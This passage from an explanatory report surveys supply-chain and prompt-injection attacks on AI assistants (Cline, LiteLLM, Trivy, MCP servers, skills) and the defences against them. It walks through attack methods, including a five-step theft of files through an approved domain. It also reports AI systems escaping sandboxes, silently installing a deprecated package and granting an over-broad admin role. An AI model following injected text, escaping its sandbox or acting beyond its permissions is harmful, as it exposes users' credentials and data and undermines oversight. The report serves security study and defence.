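Cline then compared every release since 21 December with its source code and found no other unauthorised version. This is Cline's own audit, though StepSecurity's record supports its account of the February release.

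The evidence that the attacker got the token through the issue-sorting model is circumstantial. Khan calls this the most obvious path and presumes that whoever published 2.3.0 used it, while Rizwan describes how an attacker could have done so. Neither identifies an issue that was used in the attack. If they are right, the attacker used one AI assistant to get the token, then used the token to publish an official release of a second assistant that installed a third.

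### How a security scanner exposed LiteLLM

A month later, attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, an open-source security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used. Trivy, made by Aqua Security, checks software for known flaws, and many companies run it automatically whenever they build a new version of a product.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February, when attackers exploited a mistake in Trivy's GitHub Actions setup and stole a powerful access token. According to a Docker overview of the campaign, more than 33 workflows used this token. Trivy's team discovered the theft and replaced its credentials on 1 March but, like Cline, left some of the old ones working.

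On 19 March the attackers used their remaining access to release a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also attacked the component that runs Trivy inside GitHub workflows. Users choose a version of this component by its tag, and the attackers redirected 76 of the 77 tags to malicious code, so a company could run the malware without updating anything. The malware in this component collected passwords and keys before starting the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected.

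LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their own build system. The company's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, identify three mistakes that made the theft possible:

- They had not pinned Trivy to a particular version.
- All the steps in the build shared one environment.
- That environment held long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM.

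Dholakia and Jaff believe that the attackers took the publishing credentials during a scan. On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's GitHub repository contained no malicious code, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack. A scan doesn't need publishing credentials, so separating scanning from publishing would have protected the credentials even from a malicious scanner.

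### Why LiteLLM was a valuable target

LiteLLM lets an application use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers through a single interface. A company can also run it as a gateway that handles model requests from all its applications. The gateway needs a key for each provider, so one compromised machine can expose all the keys. As with the key that Claude Code exposed, even one of these keys can give a thief access to a company's stored files.

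The library is also widely used. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) puts its downloads at 95 million in the month before the attack.

The malware took more than model keys. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists environment variables, which often hold those keys, along with database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, and cloud credentials. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) also lists cryptocurrency wallets. If the machine belonged to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run containers together, the malware also tried to read the cluster's secrets and install a back door on every machine in it.

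In LiteLLM 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the gateway and ran only when a program loaded that part of the package. Version 1.82.8 was more dangerous because installing it was enough for the code to run, as it included a file that Python runs automatically whenever it starts (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*).

That file also exposed the attack. FutureSearch, an AI research company, received 1.82.8 as a dependency of an MCP plugin running in Cursor. The malware started a new copy of Python, which ran the same file and started another copy, until the machine crashed. Without this bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for longer. An engineer investigated using Claude Code, and FutureSearch reported the malware to PyPI.

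This could happen even if the plugin and the model worked as intended. FutureSearch later counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on LiteLLM. Its *LiteLLM Hack* reports that 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. People who had never heard of LiteLLM could therefore have installed it as a dependency of another package.

### How long the malicious versions were available

LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. FutureSearch gives 46 minutes and 47,000 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads.

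PyPI's figure is probably the most reliable, because PyPI imposed the quarantine. The two download counts differ mainly because they cover different lengths of time. FutureSearch's count averages about 1,020 downloads a minute and PyPI's about 780. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the library between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their version, and that longer period is safer to use.

Many of these downloads came from automated systems, and a company's build system may hold the credentials that the malware was looking for. Automated downloads are therefore a weaker reason to expect fewer victims here than they were with the n8n plugins. None of the three sources includes a count of the machines that lost data.

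PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time accepted whatever version was newest. People who used LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because its developers had pinned the versions of its components. This may have protected many companies that ran LiteLLM as a gateway.

Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the LiteLLM attack to a worm on npm and to malicious releases of Checkmarx's scanner KICS and the Python package telnyx. The telnyx releases came later, on 27 March. The malware in Trivy was labelled as the work of TeamPCP, a known criminal group. Aqua Security warns that the label could be meant to mislead but finds the attribution plausible because the methods match the group's earlier work. According to Akamai, the ransomware group Vect has since announced a partnership with TeamPCP, which increases the danger to companies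 that have not replaced their stolen credentials.

The attack does not seem to have put people off LiteLLM. pepy.tech's *litellm* showed about 97 million downloads over 30 days in November 2026.

### The Trivy and KICS images

The attackers also published malicious Trivy images on Docker Hub. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns that anyone who downloaded certain versions between 19 and 23 March may have had credentials stolen. The attackers used Aqua Security's account, so the uploads looked like Aqua's normal activity.

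Some users received the malware without choosing a new version. On Docker Hub, the tag `latest` normally points to a project's newest image, but anyone with publishing access can point it to a different one. The attackers moved the tag again on 20 March, after Aqua had begun cleaning up. On 22 March they uploaded two more versions, 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, which had no matching release on GitHub (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trivy Supply Chain Attack Expands With New Compromised Docker Images*, 2026).

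On 22 April someone used valid Checkmarx credentials to do the same to KICS, which checks configuration files for insecure settings. Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks so far* (2026) does not say whether this was the same group. The attacker replaced five existing tags and added two new ones. The altered scanner still worked, but sent its results to the attacker. Those results often include passwords and details of a company's network from the files KICS examines.

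These images worked very differently from the one in DockerDash, where a label misled Docker's assistant:

| | DockerDash | Trivy and KICS images |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controlled | Text in the image's label | The program inside the image |
| Whose name was on the image | Any publisher's, including the attacker's own | The genuine developer's |
| What the victim had to do | Ask the assistant about the image | Run the image |
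| Whether a model had to follow instructions | Yes | No |
| What the attacker could reach | Whatever the assistant's tools could reach | Whatever the container could reach |

Asking an assistant to describe the malicious Trivy image would have been harmless, provided the image's label contained no instructions. It would also have been a poor safety check, because the description and the publisher's name would both have looked right.

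A container usually limits what a program can reach, but people often give Trivy access to the Docker socket, which programs use to control Docker. Docker warns that this access effectively gives the container full control of the machine, so a user who ran the malicious image this way should treat the whole machine as compromised.

Docker also writes that a scanner would have had "no reason to flag" the malicious Trivy image. That is true of scanners like Trivy, which look for known flaws in a program's components. A tool that looks for suspicious behaviour might have flagged the image for collecting private keys.

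Docker noticed the malicious KICS images within about half an hour. The new version had no matching release from Checkmarx, and its build records pointed to an unfamiliar repository created the day before. Docker restored the genuine images and contacted the few users who had downloaded the malicious ones. Those users still had to delete any stored copies, or their systems could have kept running the altered scanner.

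## What the cases share, where they differ and how common they are

The Trivy images ran code, while the DockerDash label needed a model to follow it, and the other cases differ in the same way. The table compares the main cases on this and other points. "Persuasion" means that the attack depended on a model following the attacker's text.

| Case | What the attacker controlled | Persuasion or code | Whose permissions | What the user did | Demonstration or real |
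|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Gordon | An image's label or Docker Hub description | Persuasion | The user's, through the assistant's tools | Asked about the image | Demonstration |
| Fake n8n nodes | A plugin on npm | Code | n8n's | Installed the node, entered credentials, ran a workflow | Real, victims unknown |
| Ni8mare | Data sent to a web form | Code | n8n's | Nothing | Demonstration, then attempts on decoys |
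| Claude Code settings | A project's settings file | Code | The user's | Opened the project and, for hooks, trusted it | Demonstration |
| Cursor and Copilot settings | A chat message or source file | Persuasion, then code | The user's | Asked about the message or file | Demonstration |
| Hades | Configuration files in hijacked repositories | Mostly code | The user's | Opened a repository | Real |
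| Invariant's adding tool | A tool description | Persuasion | The user's | Asked for a sum and approved the call | Demonstration |
| GitHub's MCP server | A public issue | Persuasion | The user's GitHub access | Asked about open issues | Demonstration |
| ContextCrush | Rules attached to documentation | Persuasion | The user's | Asked about a library | Demonstration |
| `postmark-mcp` | The server's code | Code | The user's Postmark account | Installed the server and sent email | Real |
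| ClawHavoc | Skills on ClawHub | Mostly persuasion of the user, then code | The user's | Followed the "prerequisites" | Real |
| Copied skills on skills.sh | A guide and code in the skills' repository | Both | The user's | Installed and used a skill | Real |
| AIR's web-design skill | Outside content the skill relied on | Persuasion, then code | The assistant's | Installed the skill | Demonstration on real users |
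| Plugin4Shell | A plugin's repository | Code | The user's | Nothing, if updates were automatic | Demonstration |
| Amazon Q | A prompt in an official release | Persuasion, but the code failed | The user's, including AWS access | Installed the update | Real breach |
| Cline | An issue title, then a publishing token | Probably persuasion, then code | The build system's, then the user's | Installed the release | Real |
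| LiteLLM, Trivy and KICS | Publishing credentials | Code | The user's or the build system's | Installed or ran the release | Real |

Persuading the model was enough by itself in four rows, all of them demonstrations. Every real attack relied on code at some point. Criminals may prefer code because it works every time, but persuasion may also leave fewer traces for investigators to find. Researchers have more reason to publish a new technique than an old one.

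Attackers have also used persuasion outside the laboratory. Phoenix Security's *The acceleration curve* lists TrapDoor, a May 2026 campaign in which attackers used invisible characters to hide commands in the instruction files of Cursor and Claude Code. The commands were meant to make the assistant run a "security scan" that sent out the user's secrets.

### Authority that nobody meant to give

In most of these cases, content accepted for one purpose gained control over something else. Ask Gordon fetched a label to describe an image, and the label's text determined the next command. Cline's workflow accepted issue titles as bug reports. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy to look for flaws, in an environment that also held the credentials for publishing their product.

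*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of authority for skills. Installing a skill gives its author authority to direct the assistant, but no access that the assistant didn't already have. A malicious skill turns the assistant into a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its own access. A hostile label or tool result does the same, except that the user never chose to install it.

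It fits the LiteLLM release less well, because users meant to run the code they downloaded but were wrong about who had published it.

Many of the cases also involve a chain of software in which each part relies on another to check the content. Docker's gateway trusted the assistant, which trusted the metadata. The dispute over how MCP starts local servers followed the same pattern. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* describes how OX Security traced one flaw from an application called GPT Researcher to a LangChain library and then to Anthropic's MCP code. LangChain and Anthropic both called the behaviour expected, and Anthropic also noted that the user had to approve the change. But the user may reasonably assume that the library would refuse a dangerous change.

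OX Security later showed that a user's approval of a harmless request may also cover a harmful one. In a test reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, a malicious MCP server asked Claude Code for a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested a file of passwords and keys and received it without another prompt. According to OX Security's summary, Anthropic replied that this is how "always allow" works, and that the model's ability to spot malicious content is a best effort and should not count as a security boundary. The test used Haiku 3.5, an old and small model. A newer one might have refused, but Anthropic's reply suggests that users shouldn't depend on that.

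### What a better model or stronger isolation would change

A model that ignored instructions in metadata would have stopped both attacks on Ask Gordon, but not the fake n8n node, whose code ran whenever the workflow ran.

Isolation, by contrast, could have kept the n8n node away from the server's files and environment variables, though the node would still have received the Google Ads credentials that the user typed into its form. Isolation would not have helped in the GitHub demonstration, where the assistant misused a tool it had permission to use. Neither measure would have stopped `postmark-mcp`, which misused access it needed to do its job.

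In most rows of the table, the user did something ordinary, such as asking a question or opening a project. Warning people about suspicious requests would help mainly against ClawHavoc, where many victims had to paste a stranger's script into the Terminal.

### OX Security's and Noma's surveys

None of these cases shows how common such attacks are. The largest survey is OX Security's *Plug and Pray*, published in November 2026, which covers 542,207 open-source components analysed between July and October. They include npm and PyPI packages, MCP servers and skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports these shares for the MCP servers and skills that OX Security flagged as suspicious:

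| What OX Security found | Flagged MCP servers | Flagged skills |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | 0% |

These percentages cover only flagged components, so the rates among all components could be much lower. If a company flagged 100 of 10,000 servers and 22 of the 100 contained prompt injection, the rate among all servers would be 0.22%. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't report how many servers or skills were flagged, so nobody can work out from these percentages how likely a given server or skill is to be malicious.

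The 0% for skills probably reflects the format more than attackers' preferences. Installing a skill usually means copying a folder, so no code runs during installation, though a script in the folder can still run later. The 16% for servers would also exclude code like the extra line in `postmark-mcp`, which acted only when the server sent an email. The figures therefore support a narrower conclusion than OX Security's claim that malicious instructions are more common than malicious code in some ecosystems.

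OX Security also found that 82%, apparently of the malicious MCP servers, were already malicious in the first version it observed. If that reading is right, `postmark-mcp`, with its fifteen working versions, was unusual, and comparing a new version with an older one would catch only a minority of malicious servers.

For its May 2026 study, Noma checked "hundreds" of popular MCP servers and skills for eight kinds of risky capability, according to Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You're Not Governing* (2026). It found high-risk capabilities in 76% of the MCP servers used in organisations, and at least one risky characteristic in 62% of popular skills. The most common capability was changing data or the state of a system, which 60% of the servers and 57% of the skills could do.

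Noma's figures describe how much damage an attacker could do after taking control of an assistant, not actual attacks. A risky capability can be necessary for a tool to work, since a calendar tool must be able to make changes to book a meeting. Help Net Security writes that each of Noma's dangerous combinations has a "real incident" attached, but its examples include DockerDash and ContextCrush, which were both demonstrations.

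### What academic studies count

Pandey and colleagues measured capability, risk and malice separately in the same set of skills. Most of them work for a company, Metano Labs, but they publish their definitions and error checks. They scanned 6,309 listings from ClawHub and another marketplace, skillsmp, in July and August 2026:

- 4,431 listings (70%) had at least one elevated capability, such as running commands or reading credentials.
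- 3,089 (49%) carried risk, which depended on how far those capabilities reached.
- 338 (5.4%) received a verdict of suspicious or malicious.

Some 628 listings met all three conditions of the lethal trifecta, but the researchers observed no leak from them. Even the 5.4% includes many skills that may not harm the people who install them. About a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were hacking tools published openly as skills, which security testers also use.

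The verdicts were based on a language model's scores, and when the researchers scanned 89 listings again, 84% kept the same verdict. They also read in full 140 of the listings judged benign and found no missed threats. The sample left out the most popular skills and those nobody used, so the 5.4% rate does not apply to either marketplace as a whole. Risk rose with popularity on both marketplaces, which suggests Noma's figures for popular skills would be too high for skills in general.

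Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) set a much stricter standard in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. They collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 and found suspicious patterns in 4,287. They ran those in isolated containers with fake credentials as bait. Two researchers then reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection.

That figure is a lower bound because each run lasted at most 60 seconds and could miss malicious behaviour. When the researchers re-examined 413 of the unconfirmed candidates, 93% contained triggers that the test had not set off. Pandey and colleagues' rate is more than thirty times higher, and much of the gap is probably because they relied on a model's verdict, while the lower figure counts only behaviour observed during a run.

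Scanners often disagree about which skills to flag. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 by all five. The researchers then took 2,887 cases that two tools had flagged and compared each skill with the GitHub project around it. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

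The 0.52% is a share of flagged cases, like OX Security's percentages, and the sample excluded ClawHub, where the ClawHavoc skills had appeared. The method also treats a skill as somewhat less suspicious if it matches the repository around it. The attacker on skills.sh copied Paperclip's entire repository, so the malicious skills there might have passed. The study is better evidence that scanners raise many false alarms than that malicious skills are rare.

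Studies of MCP servers mostly look for flaws in legitimate software. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 live servers out of the 640 its researchers had confirmed, and 68 of the vulnerabilities it found received identifiers in GitHub's advisory system. For Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI system searched the code of 19,000 servers and reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second pass removed obvious errors and left just over 15,000. The researchers then gave a random sample of 2,287 to a different model, which accepted 438 (19%), and people still had to review those.

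Headlines often omit these distinctions. Snyk found that 1,467 of 3,984 skills had at least one security flaw of any severity, such as careless handling of passwords. In its headline, as Holzbauer and colleagues cite it, Snyk called these "1467 Malicious Payloads". Snyk's technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), says that its staff counted copies of the same skill separately in their total of 76 confirmed cases and had not reviewed everything their scanner flagged.

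Copies matter because a few publishers can upload many of them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a count of at least 1,184 malicious skills in ClawHavoc, 677 of them from a single account. Publishing on ClawHub required only a main file and an account more than a week old. In November, Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reported another count, from the security company Acronis, but did not give the number of skills Acronis had checked.

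The number of successful attacks is even harder to establish. Manifold Security keeps a list of publicly reported cases in which an AI agent took harmful actions its operator did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the list had 59 entries by 30 October 2026. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and the median delay before disclosure was 70 days. The list also includes incidents other than supply chain attacks, and it can't include cases that victims never noticed or never told anyone about.

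### Is this ordinary supply chain risk under a new name?

A sceptic could say that assistants are just the latest software to be attacked through poisoned packages, stolen publishing credentials and careless code. Holzbauer and colleagues tend towards this view. Under the heading "New Ecosystem, Familiar Risks", they compare skill marketplaces with package managers and app stores, which also have abandoned projects and weak checks on publishers.

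Much of the evidence supports the sceptical view that these are ordinary software supply-chain problems. The fake n8n nodes, `postmark-mcp`, LiteLLM and the scanner images would all have worked even if language models had never existed. Plugin4Shell came from a missing check on a download. According to OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief*, a worm already known from npm has also spread through an entry in the official MCP Registry that linked to a clean PyPI package and a malicious GitHub repository. npm packages account for 79% of the traces of attacks in Phoenix Security's collection.

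*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) offers similar evidence. It started from 119 CVE records and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities in MCP software, most of them familiar kinds, such as command injection and access to files outside a permitted folder. But CVE records are a poor way to find attacks by persuasion. Neither of the Ask Gordon flaws received a CVE number, so a study of this kind could not have counted them.

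The sceptic's account fails for Ask Gordon, the adding tool, the GitHub issue and ContextCrush. An ordinary program that displays a label or an issue doesn't follow instructions written in it. ClawHavoc exploited people's tendency to fall for written instructions, but software that reads a stranger's text and then acts with its owner's permissions is new at this scale. Liu and colleagues examined 157 malicious skills and found 84.2% of the security problems in the main instruction file and only 8.5% in program code. A scanner limited to code would therefore miss most of these problems, though they are not necessarily all prompt injections, because the text may simply point to a script to download.

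In the cases of Hades, Cline and the copied skills on skills.sh, attackers combined text aimed at a model with conventional malware or a stolen token. The text gave them an extra way in, or probably the first one, and they used the malware or token for the rest of the attack.

SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* argues that the new danger comes from permissions. It considers a malicious skill far more dangerous than a poisoned npm package because the assistant already has access to the user's email, files and internal systems. This is only partly convincing, since LiteLLM's malware also ran with its victims' permissions and took their cloud credentials. An assistant does combine many kinds of access in one place, but an n8n server does too.

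The assistant may now choose the component itself, which is more likely to be new. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a Glow Labs study of coding sessions in which an assistant installed or suggested an abandoned MCP server. In 98% of those sessions, the package's name appeared to come from the model's training data. The figure covers only sessions that involved an abandoned server, so it doesn't show how often assistants choose badly. Four of the servers' flaws are serious and will not be fixed in the archived repository, though nobody has reported an attack through them. In one session, the assistant looked up the package on npm, received a deprecation notice, and installed the package without telling the user.

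## Defences in the assistant: limiting what untrusted text can cause

Scanners disagree about which skills are malicious, so some hostile text will reach the model. Developers can ask a person to check each action, restrict what the assistant can do, train the model to ignore injected instructions, or design the software so that untrusted text never determines what the assistant does. Much of the evidence on how well these measures work comes from Anthropic, which was mostly testing its own products.

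### Human confirmation

Docker's main fix for Ask Gordon was to make it ask for the user's approval before running a tool. This stops an injected tool call if the request shows the harmful part and the user reads it. But in Invariant's experiment with the adding tool, Cursor's request hid the stolen key, and users often don't read such requests.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article *How we contain Claude across products* put the figure at about 93%. Most requests are for safe commands that a careful reader would also approve, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness.

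In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not risking their own files, so programmers may be more careful on their own machines. People who approve quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner, which may explain part of the decline. Even so, the testers missed an obvious danger about six times in seven, and an attacker would try to make the command look harmless.

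Many users also bypass the confirmation requests. By June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing any shell command. Another 43% had a rule allowing any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with confirmation switched off.

People push back more when asked to approve a whole plan. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, though many of these users probably have no safety concern and just want a different approach. Anthropic found in its usage data that experienced users approve more actions automatically than new users but also interrupt the assistant more often. Interrupting works only if the user notices the problem in time, and Pillar's attack on Ask Gordon took seconds.

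### Automatic approval

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans have started in auto mode, unless the user had already chosen another setting. In this mode, a classifier (a model trained to sort things into categories) checks each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

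In the same study, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both checks would still have let 110 through.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the study because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

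Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Part of the second test used attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement was not limited to known examples.

A classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes has little evidence of an attack when the user supplies the malicious instruction. During an internal security exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and the theft succeeded in 24 of them.

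Auto mode now has a list of actions that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks, including sending secrets outside. Anthropic does not report repeating the exercise with this rule. It still recommends that people review the assistant's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Least privilege and sandboxing

Least privilege means giving an assistant only the access its task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an assistant into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there.

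In an incident inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode's classifier caught the mismatch. If the assistant's own account had lacked permission to grant that role, the grant would have failed even if the classifier had missed it.

Least privilege limits the damage an attacker can do but can still leave sensitive data exposed. In Docker Desktop, Ask Gordon's read-only permissions prevented DockerDash from running commands, but an attacker could still collect passwords and keys because the permissions did not limit what the assistant could read.

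A sandbox is a boundary around a running program that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own system and files. The boundary applies whatever the model generates, so it doesn't depend on the model noticing an attack. Anthropic uses a different kind for each of its three main products:

| Product | Where commands run | What they can reach |
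|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files from that session, and nothing on the user's machine |
| Claude Code with its sandbox on | The user's machine, under restrictions from the operating system | Most files for reading, the project folder for writing, and no network by default |
| Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work | A virtual machine on the user's computer | The folders the user has shared, and approved websites |

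The sandbox in Claude Code reduced permission requests by 84%, because the assistant no longer has to ask before actions that stay inside the sandbox. This also makes it easier for users to take the remaining requests seriously.

Each arrangement leaves gaps. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the restrictions to each command, and an injected instruction or a tired user can get it to run a command without them. Anthropic moved the MCP servers that users install locally out of Cowork's virtual machine, partly because some have to work with databases and other programs on the user's computer. A server like `postmark-mcp` would therefore run with the same freedom as any other installed program.

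Models can also find flaws in a sandbox. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw to read files outside its sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. Earlier Claude models had escaped a sandbox to finish a task, so a model might also escape if an attacker asked it to.

Sandboxes are also "high-maintenance", according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, because each new capability needs its own configuration. That gives users a reason to turn the restrictions off. A virtual machine can also hide the assistant from a company's security software, which detects only one large program and can't inspect what happens inside it.

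### Limits on outgoing traffic

Claude Code's sandbox lets the assistant read most files, so preventing data theft depends mainly on blocking network access. A complete block is rarely practical because many tasks involve looking something up or downloading a component. Developers therefore usually allow traffic to a list of approved domains.

Claude Cowork had such a list, and it had to include Anthropic's own address because the product can't work without it. An outside researcher used that address to get data out:

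1. The user's shared folder contains a malicious file with hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. The model follows the instructions and reads other files in the folder.
3. The assistant uploads those files to Anthropic's file storage service, using the attacker's key.
4. The software that checks outgoing traffic sees an approved address and lets the upload through.
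5. The files arrive in the attacker's account.

Anthropic concluded that an approved domain is a "capability grant", because approving it permits everything the site lets a visitor do. Cowork now accepts requests to Anthropic's address only if they carry the session's own credential.

Leaving the domain off the list was an option for webhook.site in Antigravity's case, but not here. The same problem affects any site where people can both read and publish. A programmer who approves GitHub so that the assistant can download code may also have approved posting the company's files to a public repository. A useful rule has to cover the action and the account as well as the address.

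### Training models to resist injection

Developers also train models to recognise and ignore instructions in untrusted text. Published success rates for attacks have fallen considerably, at least for some models.

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, built its Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers. The version in Anthropic's system card of 1 September 2026 has 37 scenarios, in which an assistant writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through its screen. Gray Swan took 1,804 attacks from public competitions, selecting ones that worked against many models. The table gives Anthropic's figures for the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

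| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Not given | Not given | 9.2% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among the models from other companies, and most of the others were between 24% and 53% after 15 attempts. Anthropic chose to publish this comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests. Shaikh and Montaruli, who work for neither company, found a similar rate of 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 in their own test with hostile tool servers.

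The figure for Fable 5.1 is based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. In 23% of runs, another safety filter passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, though attacks succeeded about as rarely in those runs. Fable 5.1 was weaker when it operated a computer through the screen, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.0% for tool calls.

A model's measured attack success rate also depends on which attacks are used and how the test is run. In July, Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. In September, the figure for the same model was 4.8%, but that test included nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, and the safety filters operated differently.

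Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks can also make it look stronger than it is. Many published filters have failed adaptive tests, in which the attacker adjusts each attempt to the defence.

Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. In the July test, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5 with reasoning turned on, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in each of 13 scenarios. Probes, which check each tool result for signs of an injection before the model acts on it, reduced these figures to 0.18% and four scenarios.

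Shade had been refined against earlier models, so an attacker refined against Opus 5 itself might have done better. Anthropic argues that the test is otherwise generous to the attacker, since a real attacker usually doesn't know the victim's setup and risks detection with each attempt. That is less reassuring for a product anyone can install, such as Claude Code, because an attacker can rehearse on their own copy for as long as they like.

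Training and other safeguards work better together. In 129 web browsing scenarios with ten attempts each, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without additional safeguards and never with auto mode. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported this result but also noted OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 other scenarios, ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attacks succeeded in Codex's equivalent mode and 19.03% when Codex had full access. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and did not adapt them to any of the tested models. Anthropic says OpenAI has since updated Codex's review mode, which could change the result.

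### Why a small failure rate adds up

If an assistant has probability *p* of following each hostile document it reads, independently of the others, the chance that it follows at least one of *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 1,000 hostile documents, that chance is about 63% when *p* is 0.1% and over 99.99% when *p* is 1%.

Most documents are harmless, so it matters how quickly an assistant reads 1,000 hostile ones. If one document in 1,000 is hostile, a company whose assistants read 100,000 documents a day would reach 1,000 hostile ones in ten days. Someone who uses an assistant for their own projects might never reach that many.

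Real attempts are not fully independent. If every attempt in the Shade test had had the same independent 0.56% chance of success, Shade would have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios, not 13. An older test shows this pattern more strongly. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, when it operated a computer through the screen, succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts would have reached that rate after about eight tries.

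Attacks therefore succeed mostly in situations where a model is weak. The formula overstates the danger for an assistant that never encounters those situations and understates it for one that encounters them daily.

Some risk remains even if no attack succeeds in testing. If attempts were independent, 720 failed attacks in a row would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 1,000 hostile documents succeeds would be about 98%.

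### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the text

The measures so far leave the model free to choose its next action after reading a stranger's text. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes that freedom. Suppose the choir secretary asks an assistant to send the rehearsal timetable to the person who requested it today. Following the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), the request would go through these steps:

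1. A planning model receives only the secretary's request. It writes a short program that finds today's email about rehearsals, extracts the sender's address, opens the timetable and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from the email, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an address.
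4. The interpreter attaches a record to each value that states where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the call and these records, then allows or denies it.

If the email also contains a request for the membership list, the quarantined model may treat it as an instruction. But the program has no step for opening the list, and nothing in the email can add one.

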